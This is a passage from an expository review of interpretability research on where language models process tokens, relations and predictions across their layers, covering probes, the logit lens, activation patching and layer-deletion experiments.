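# Stages of reasoning across the layers of language models: where token information becomes abstract relational structure

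## How a language model computes across layers and across written steps

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built blocks called layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. Many studies report that reasoning is divided into stages, each a contiguous range of layers that performs one kind of computation. In the usual account, the early layers deal with words, some interior layers represent rules and relations, and the late layers prepare the next word. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), for instance, report in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that abstract rules form in the middle layers. Such a claim can mean several things, and telling them apart requires knowing something about how a transformer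 computes.

### The residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a browser tool for looking inside models. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, a layer adds to its input and does not replace it. In symbols:

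h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention part adds, and m(l) is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. The value of the stream at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. Attention runs first, so the MLP works on h(l) + a(l). The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final hidden state at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Only the prediction at the last position matters when the model is producing new text.

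The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It calculates how well the current position matches each position it can access, which never includes later ones, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the information from those positions accordingly. One set of weights determines where the head copies from, and a separate set determines what it copies. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head matches the second "Aunt" to the first to find the word that followed it, then copies "Sally" to the current position, where it can serve as the prediction.

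An MLP transforms the vector at one position and has no access to any other. If a hidden state already contains something like "Michael Jordan" and "sport", an MLP may combine them into a representation of basketball. It can compare a word with the word three places back only after an attention head has moved information about the earlier word to the current position. Computing any relation between tokens therefore requires attention in at least one layer.

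### Up through the layers and along the tokens

Computation in a transformer runs in two directions. Each token's hidden state passes up through the layers, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones within the same layer. For example, the heads of layer 20 read the vectors that entered layer 20 at earlier positions. Information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one inside the network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes these paths as going only "up" or "right".

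Suppose a model with 32 layers arrives at an intermediate result in layer 30 while processing some token. Only layers 31 and 32 can use that result, at this position and at later ones. Layers 1 to 30 have already run at this position, and at later positions they have no access to the output of layer 30. If the rest of the problem needs ten more layers of work, the remaining two layers are not enough.

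Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from a model's later layers to its earlier ones only through the text it writes. The model picks a token from its final probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. The new token enters at the first layer, and every layer can then work on what it expresses. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in this way before its answer. Under direct prompting, the model has to answer without one.

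The architecture thus limits how many serial steps a model can take within one token, a serial step being one that needs the result of the step before. In a single pass through L layers, information travels at most L steps (He, Fan and colleagues, *Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. If we assume for simplicity that the model performs one operation per layer, it needs four layers to calculate ((4 + 9) × 3 − 5) × 2. A chain of a hundred such operations would not fit into 32 layers unless the model found a shortcut that merges several of them. If the model writes down each result, every operation gets a new pass through all 32 layers, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this point.

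Assuming one operation per layer is crude, since each layer performs many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead counted the longest possible sequence of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between reading a text and producing one token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text raises the bound by 20 operations, whereas writing one more token gives the model another pass, with its own bound of over 11,000. These figures are limits set by the architecture, and how much of that depth a trained model uses is an empirical question.

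Reasoning models solve far fewer competition mathematics problems without their written steps. He and colleagues tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH-500 and AIME problem sets, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when they erased the chain of thought. Part of that drop may come from training, because developers train these models to write at length before they answer, and nobody knows the best score that a single pass could reach on these problems.

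When a model writes out its reasoning, it runs through all its layers again for each token it generates. Layer 30 runs after layer 5 within one token, but layer 5 at the next token runs after layer 30 at the current one. The order of stages within a single pass therefore may not be the order in which the model works through a written solution.

### Abstract relational structure

Abstract relational structure is the part of a text's content that stays the same when its words change. Zhang and colleagues study it with very short sequences. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words, but both follow the pattern ABBA, in which the outer two tokens match and the inner two match. An abstract rule is a set of relations among tokens, like this one, that stays the same when the tokens change.

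Suppose the hidden states at the final token are similar for "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The sequences share no words, but the states could be similar just because both sequences are lists of four short English nouns. Ruling this out requires a third sequence, such as "cat dog cat dog", which contains the same words as "cat dog dog cat", each the same number of times, but follows the rule ABAB instead of ABBA. If the state for "cat dog dog cat" is more similar to the one for "oil pig pig oil" than to the one for "cat dog cat dog", it must contain information about the arrangement of the tokens, that is, the relation.

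The relation cannot be present before the first layer, because the vector at the last position encodes only the token itself ("cat" in one sequence and "oil" in the other) and at most its position. A model that follows the rule must compute the relation in its layers, and a transformer could do this in at least two ways. A head in an early layer might mark the third token as a repeat of the second, and a head in a later layer might then carry this mark to the fourth token, where another head has found the match with the first. Alternatively, the heads of a single layer might bring all three earlier words to the last position and leave the comparison to the MLP. Only experiments can show at what depth the relation arises in a trained model.

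The question has some importance beyond pattern puzzles. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) assume that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are connected. On that view, the place where relations form inside a model is also the place to look for any understanding it has.

### Four instruments

Much of the evidence comes from four techniques. Linear probes and the logit lens read hidden states without changing them. Activation patching and ablation change the computation and measure the effect on the output.

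A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and converts the result into probabilities. Training the probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. To look for the ABBA rule, researchers could collect the hidden states of many sequences at one layer, label each with its rule, train the probe on some and test it on the rest, then repeat the process for every layer.

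The logit lens applies a model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to show which token the model would predict if it ended at that layer. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method using GPT-2. When the input text broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones.

Activation patching copies an activation (any internal vector) from one run of a model into another to see whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace a chosen activation, such as one layer's MLP output, with the saved version, and measure how far the prediction moves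 from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the information that differs between the two prompts affects the prediction.

Researchers ablate, or disable, a component to find out what the model can no longer do without it. They set the output of a head or an MLP to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts. To ablate a whole layer, they drop both a(l) and m(l), so that h(l) passes unchanged to the next layer. Ablation removes everything the component contributes, while patching with a closely matched prompt swaps only the detail that differs between the two prompts.

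### What "reasoning happens in layer 20" can mean

The claim that reasoning happens in layer 20 may mean that the relevant information is readable there, that layer 20 writes it, that the model uses it there, or that the finding holds for every task and model. Each experimental design in the following sections tests only some of these claims. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw closely related distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and show that neuroscientists also had to learn them when they moved from finding a selective neuron to explaining what it contributes.

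Information is readable in the hidden state h(20) if a probe or another reading method can recover it, but this doesn't show which layer added it. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the stream persists until another layer deletes it. If layer 8 writes the rule ABBA into the stream, a probe may find it at every layer from 8 to the last.

Layer 20 writes the difference between the vector that leaves it and the vector that enters it, h(21) − h(20), which equals a(20) + m(20). *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) defines a layer's contribution this way in its study of Llama 3.1 70B, and Zhang and colleagues train probes on the same difference. But a layer can write a relation without working it out, because a head may have copied the finished result from an earlier token.

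A model uses information at some depth if changing it there changes the output accordingly. Information that probes can read often fails this test. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for the relation between a concept and its parent category in four models. Probe-like readouts recovered it in all four, with accuracies between about 0.5 and 0.9, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the heads that best encode a prompt's time horizon are almost entirely different from the heads that make a causal difference. Information can also affect the output when probes can barely read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the states of the image patches that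 show the objects influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count easily from the same patches, but altering those states had no effect on the answer.

If patching the hidden state at layer 20 changes the answer, later layers depend on something the residual stream carries at that depth. This doesn't explain what computation is being done. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a component matters (causal relevance) from what operation it performs (causal role). For example, disabling a layer that only carries the words "cat" and "dog" to later layers could hurt performance on ABBA as much as disabling the layer that compares them.

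Showing that a stage exists in general requires evidence from many tasks and models. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers, so that layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. Whether functions sit at matching relative depths is uncertain even in simple cases. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia model, each in nine versions that differed only in their random starting point. These heads emerged at nearly the same point in training in all the models, after about 2 billion tokens. Their depth varied considerably more, both among versions of one size and especially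 between sizes. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters and the behavior is elementary, so the finding does not refute a common middle stage in large models, but it does mean that a stage found in one model cannot be assumed to exist in another.

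## Removing and skipping layers, and whether harder problems use more of them

Removing a layer is the most direct way to test whether a model needs it. The appendix of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early test in which deleting almost any single layer barely raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Only the first layer was crucial. This result is surprising if each layer performs a necessary step in a sequence. Later experiments covered more models and harder tasks, and removed more layers at once. They found that removing layers hurt mathematics much more than ordinary text prediction.

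### Deleting a layer or swapping neighbors

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of deleting each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapping it with its neighbor so that, for example, layer 8 ran before layer 7. Without retraining, the altered models' top-ranked token matched the originals' in 72 to 95% of cases.

The damage depended heavily on which layers were changed. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model, regardless of size, and spread its predictions over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the initial token vectors, which it converts into the form that later layers take as input. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in some models, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. Swapping two of them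 did less harm than deleting one, so the order of some neighboring layers may hardly matter.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements on 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed that every model goes through four stages.

The first is detokenization, in which the model joins fragments into words and names. Heads in early layers attend mostly to the nearest few tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 links the last fragment of a word such as "refurbishments" to its first fragment, but does not link unrelated tokens this way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* notes that the preference could weaken because deeper heads reach further back or just because they attend to more tokens at once.

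The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model works out what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Around that peak, the logit lens still showed no confident prediction, so the meaning was readable well before the model had settled on a next token.

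From about the midpoint, the model turns these features into candidate tokens, a stage called prediction ensembling. The evidence comes from certain MLP neurons, called prediction neurons, that raise the scores of a small set of tokens. They start to appear around the middle and are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. The logit lens output approaches the final prediction fastest where their number grows. To test whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes using a group of prediction neurons outperformed probes using any single neuron.

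The last stage is residual sharpening, in which the model removes unlikely candidates. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final few layers. Lad and colleagues ran each layer of a five-layer block twice, and the final prediction became more confident when the block came from the second half of the model.

Removing layers supports only part of this scheme. It separates the first layer, and less consistently the last few, from the middle layers, where deletion does less harm. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling falls within those middle layers, and the evidence for it comes entirely from probes, the logit lens and counts of neurons. The experiments also used ordinary text and word meanings, so they don't test whether a relation such as ABBA forms in the second stage. Lad and colleagues acknowledge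 that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may depart from the average. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the conference version, calls the scheme a hypothesis in its abstract.

### Removing half the layers, or shuffling them

Engineers can delete layers to reduce the compute a model needs. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the blocks of consecutive layers whose output was most similar to their input, then repaired some of the damage with a little further training (finetuning). They tested the shortened models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Llama-2 models kept nearly all their accuracy until about half the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came with about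 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. The easiest blocks to remove were deep in the network, just before the last layer.

Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. The length of math answers could explain this, because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each of ten calculations right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time. To test this explanation, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU as well. Its accuracy there stayed fairly flat, which suggests that length alone was not the problem. They concluded that shallow layers probably hold much of a model's knowledge and that deeper layers matter for computations such as mathematics.

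In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) both removed and rearranged layers of Llama2-7B. They ran the middle layers in reverse, in random order, or in parallel on the same input, averaging the outputs. Performance declined gradually in each case, and reversing or shuffling the layers did less harm than skipping them. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) also found that models tolerate shuffling of the middle layers, but not of the early layers or the last two.

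Sun and colleagues also replaced the middle layers with repeated copies of the central layer. This did more damage than any other change they tested, and much more than leaving the middle layers out. The middle layers seem to do different things while sharing a common format for their inputs and outputs.

Scores on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell most under nearly all of these changes. Running layers in parallel led to a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single pass. That would be evidence that the middle layers carry out a sequence of steps, which the tolerance on other tasks had seemed to rule out. But these comparisons depend on which tasks count as reasoning. Gromov and colleagues treat HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday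 scene, as a reasoning task and find it fragile, while Sun and colleagues treat it as a "semantic" task and find it robust.

### The layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models solved problems from GSM8K and MATH500. Accuracy collapsed when they removed layer 23 of Qwen, at a relative depth of about 0.8, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, at about 0.5. The worst deletions lowered accuracy by 60 to 80% of the baseline. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, no layer was critical, and the largest drops were 10 to 30%.

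They repeated the test on four variants of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical in all four. Later training evidently improved the models' mathematics without changing which layers it depends on. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. But in their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with a distilled version, the deeper layers became only slightly more robust, and both models still lost a lot of accuracy when early or middle layers were missing.

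The mistakes Qwen makes without layer 23 suggest that the layer has a narrower role than reasoning in general. In an example from Nepal and colleagues, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen still finds the rate of 0.4 pages per minute, divides 120 by 0.4, and converts minutes to hours, but it gets 2,400 from the division instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 makes a similar mistake, dividing 20 by 8 and getting 4. Both models keep the plan of the solution, which is the relational part, and fail at the arithmetic.

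Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, confirmed this with a test that requires no written reasoning. They gave models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. In Llama, removing a layer near the middle sharply reduced accuracy, and the layers whose removal did harm were largely the same ones that mattered for GSM8K. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a comparable loss of a basic programming skill, as the model often failed to close its parentheses. Summarization stayed mostly stable.

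Retraining recovers only some of the loss. Shrestha and colleagues removed a set of layers from Llama and finetuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions that the intact model had written. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the layers were removed. Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally.

Nepal and colleagues found that removing the MLP from Llama's layer 18 did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention part did little. An MLP has no access to other token positions, so this layer's main contribution is to transform information that earlier layers have already gathered. In Qwen's layer 23, both parts mattered.

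Nepal and colleagues also hypothesize that the model might relate different kinds of token to one another in the region that contains the critical layers. They clustered the hidden states of a long math prompt at each layer and compared the clusters with those after the first layer, where similar tokens such as numbers are likely to be grouped together. The clusters changed most in that region. They call this analysis exploratory, and it used a single prompt per task.

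### Interpreting the damage

If deleting a layer lowers accuracy, the rest of the model depends on that layer in some way. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because it can overstate or understate the layer's importance.

Deletion can make a layer look more important than it is, because it gives the next layer an input unlike those it was trained on. In Gromov and colleagues' account of the residual stream, layer l normally computes its update from the hidden state h(l). If layer l − 1 is missing, layer l has to use h(l − 1) instead, and the discrepancy carries through every later layer. The harm may be greater the more the two hidden states differ. Deleting an early layer also disturbs more of the layers that follow, which partly explains why early deletions do more damage. Some of that extra damage would be expected even if early layers did nothing special.

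Other layers may also compensate for a missing one and make it look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted an attention layer while a model recalled facts and found that another attention layer made up for some of the loss. They call this self-repair, and it occurred even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained it.

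Neighboring layers also interact in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one has just written. The cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as about −0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. When they made a layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer therefore also changes what the next layer does, and the measured damage is the net result of both changes. The corrections were especially frequent on numbers and punctuation, which may complicate ablations on mathematics in particular. They can't be the general reason models survive deletion, because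 the researchers found none in GPT-2, which survives it well.

Which layers seem important also depends on how answers are scored. Song and colleagues deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities that the models gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to generate answers to the same questions as text, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. This doesn't fit easily with the flat curve that Gromov and colleagues got for written reasoning on MMLU, although they used a much larger model and removed blocks of layers.

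Even a perfectly measured dependence would leave open whether a layer does the arithmetic or only carries the numbers to one that does.

### Running layers twice

If some layers do a useful step of reasoning, running them again might help. *CircuitProbe* (2026) cites gains of 5 to 16% on standard benchmarks from duplicating a short block of layers without changing the weights. The useful block was layers 7 to 9 in Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12 to 14 in Devstral-24B, and these locations follow no known pattern in the models' depth, width or training data. *CircuitProbe* proposes finding such blocks without running benchmarks, by measuring how quickly the amount of change from layer to layer stabilizes. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also repeats a range of layers in unmodified models, blending the results to keep the hidden states stable, and describes the gains as "modest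 but consistent".

Models can also learn to use repeated layers. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) reports that pretrained models scored higher on GSM8K and MATH after being converted to loop their middle layers and trained further. In one Llama model, the loop covered six layers, with four ordinary layers on either side. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared six possible four-layer blocks in one model and found that looping one of the two middle blocks, layers 8 to 11 or 12 to 15, usually worked best. *T^2MLR* (2026) adds a recurrent path through the middle layers from one token to the next. After brief finetuning on mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 39.9% on GSM8K with this path and 35.8% without it. On MATH500, the scores were 18.0% and 12.8%. In the smaller models that *T^2MLR* tested on reasoning tasks, recurrence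 through the middle layers consistently beat recurrence through the whole stack.

These results suggest that extra computation is useful in the middle of the network, but they don't show that this computation is reasoning. Lad and colleagues also improved benchmark scores by repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the model's depth, and they attribute the improvement to sharper predictions. Either reasoning or sharper predictions could explain a higher score after repetition, and telling them apart would require measuring what the second pass changes.

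### Depth and difficulty

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found no sign that models use more layers on problems with more steps, as would be expected if they worked through the steps in order within a single pass. Its main experiments skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed those contributions considerably, whereas skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the model's prediction about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to do necessary work without building on one another.

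A variant of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The study concludes that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token, which agrees with the last two stages proposed by Lad and colleagues. This is also compatible with a critical layer at relative depth 0.8 in Qwen, because the result of a division is the next thing the model has to write.

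To test whether harder problems rely more on deep layers, the study calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset, and across questions that require different numbers of linked facts. The study also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. The larger model therefore appeared to spread the same computation over more layers rather than add new steps. This result also lends some support to comparing models by relative depth, at least within one family.

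*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that models effectively used about the same share of their layers regardless of model size, task difficulty, or training to write long chains of thought. Nepal and colleagues' deletion results are consistent with this, since the same layers were critical at every difficulty level of MATH500.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, object that these measurements were too coarse because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer and the difficulty levels were loosely defined. A model that writes out its solution can also handle a harder problem by writing more tokens, without needing more layers for any of them.

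Curth and colleagues therefore used short family stories whose answer is a single token. In one two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The text stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relationship to Michael, and the model should continue with "daughter". Longer stories require it to combine up to ten relations. The task is much closer to abstract relational structure than GSM8K, because the names don't matter and there is no arithmetic.

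They read the final position with the logit lens in pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, words for family relations became the top predictions about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In some of the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories.

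They also used activation patching to see when information moves from a word to later positions. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. Then they restored the original hidden state at that word in a single layer and checked whether the original answer came back. Once later positions have collected the information, restoring it at the word no longer brings back the original answer. In longer stories, which had more relations to combine, this happened at earlier layers, so the models used more layers to combine them.

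This evidence is limited because the difference in the logit lens appears only in some large models, and the patching results rest on at most 30 stories per setting. Information also seemed to reach the final position earlier in longer stories, but this pattern disappeared when Curth and colleagues used stories with more varied relations. The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable in the model's output vocabulary, but the model may have worked it out earlier in another form. Still, the patching result contradicts the claim that pretrained models use depth the same way for every problem.

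Finetuning made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which added small trainable corrections to the attention parts and left everything else unchanged. Fully finetuned models, especially the larger ones, reached the answers to longer stories at later layers. They also used much more of their depth to combine relations, but lost their general ability to model language. LoRA models kept that ability. On longer stories, they began combining relations earlier and finished later, but their answers emerged in the logit lens at about the same depth for all lengths.

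On stories of 11 to 15 steps, longer than any in training, the LoRA models kept their accuracy and the fully finetuned ones got worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to use its whole depth for ten steps has no layers left for fifteen. But the long stories may contain shortcuts. The generator allows only three generations, so it has to fill them with siblings, and adding a brother to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. A LoRA model may therefore not need to compose all fifteen relations.

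General language training may keep pretrained models from using their depth more flexibly. Curth and colleagues point out that such a model has to reserve its early layers for assembling words, while a model that only solves family puzzles does not. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports an experiment that gives this explanation some support. Models of 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on mathematics, used more layers for later steps of a calculation, while a finetuned Llama model mostly did not. The comparison used only a handful of examples.

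## Reading the content of hidden states layer by layer

Researchers study what information the hidden states hold at each layer by training probes, comparing the hidden states of different inputs, or feeding a hidden state back into the model and examining the output. Deleting a layer can show that the model depends on it, but not what information the hidden states hold at that depth. Much of this work reports that information appears in a regular order across the layers. Whether that order reflects steps of reasoning depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

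### Syntax before semantics in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes to predict eight kinds of linguistic label from its layers. They used two methods to find which layers were most useful for each kind. In the first, the probe learned how much weight to give each layer in a mixture of all of them, and a high weight indicated a useful layer. In the second, they gave the probe access to one more layer at a time and measured how much its score improved.

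In the 24-layer version of BERT, both methods placed parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information tended to sit in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across nearly the whole network. But the methods gave different depths for many tasks, with the score improving most in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights being larger for layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

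The order also holds only on average, and a simpler decision can change after one about meaning has been made. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labeled Toronto as a city. The label changed to the correct one, organization, only after Toronto's semantic role as the one getting "smoked" had become clear.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe that identifies nouns with 97% accuracy may be extracting the part of speech from the hidden state, or it may only be recognizing the word and have memorized during training that "table" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict these labels from the same hidden states. Since the labels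 are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

They ran the test on ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe on its first layer reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites this work to explain its choice of linear probes.

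*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* guards against a second kind of leak. Hidden states from the same written solution resemble each other, so the paper never tests a probe on a question used to train it.

Control tasks can change which layer appears to represent a property best. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 points) than at the first (26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from word identity, which a probe can read more easily there. The same bias could make other properties appear to form in earlier layers than they do.

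The control task has its own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives each word a single label, so that "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas real labels vary with context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but a separate test suggested the opposite. For a rule such as ABBA, a more direct precaution is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data, as with the cross-vocabulary probes in the next section.

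### Best layers and ranges of layers

Researchers often summarize their probes by naming the layer with the highest score, but that layer can score barely higher than others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed three models for truthfulness, sentiment and a property of questions from the PopQA dataset. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From three-eighths of the way up the model, the score for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers. In Qwen, the best layer averaged 0.960 and the layer the study used averaged 0.957, a difference that gives little reason to call either one the layer where the model represents truthfulness.

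Rankings of tasks by depth can be just as fragile. Bouwens (2026), in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 linear probes on four models to recognize which of 16 categories a prompt belonged to. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. The exact order depended on how Bouwens scaled the hidden states beforehand. The order under the default scaling had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order from unscaled states, and 0.101 with the order from states rescaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore distinguishes only early, middle and late layers, and claims no causal mechanism.

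The 215 prompts amount to about 13 per category, which is very few for training probes on such long vectors. Probes could detect logical reasoning in early layers, but this is weak evidence of when a model reasons, because a probe might identify a logic puzzle by its vocabulary before the model has done anything to solve it.

Even a clear peak leaves out how the model arrived there. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, such as credibility, negation and temporal order, through 35 models. At each layer Henry compared the hidden states of contrasting texts, for instance credible and non-credible ones, by their separation:

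S(l) = distance between the two group averages at layer l / typical spread within the groups

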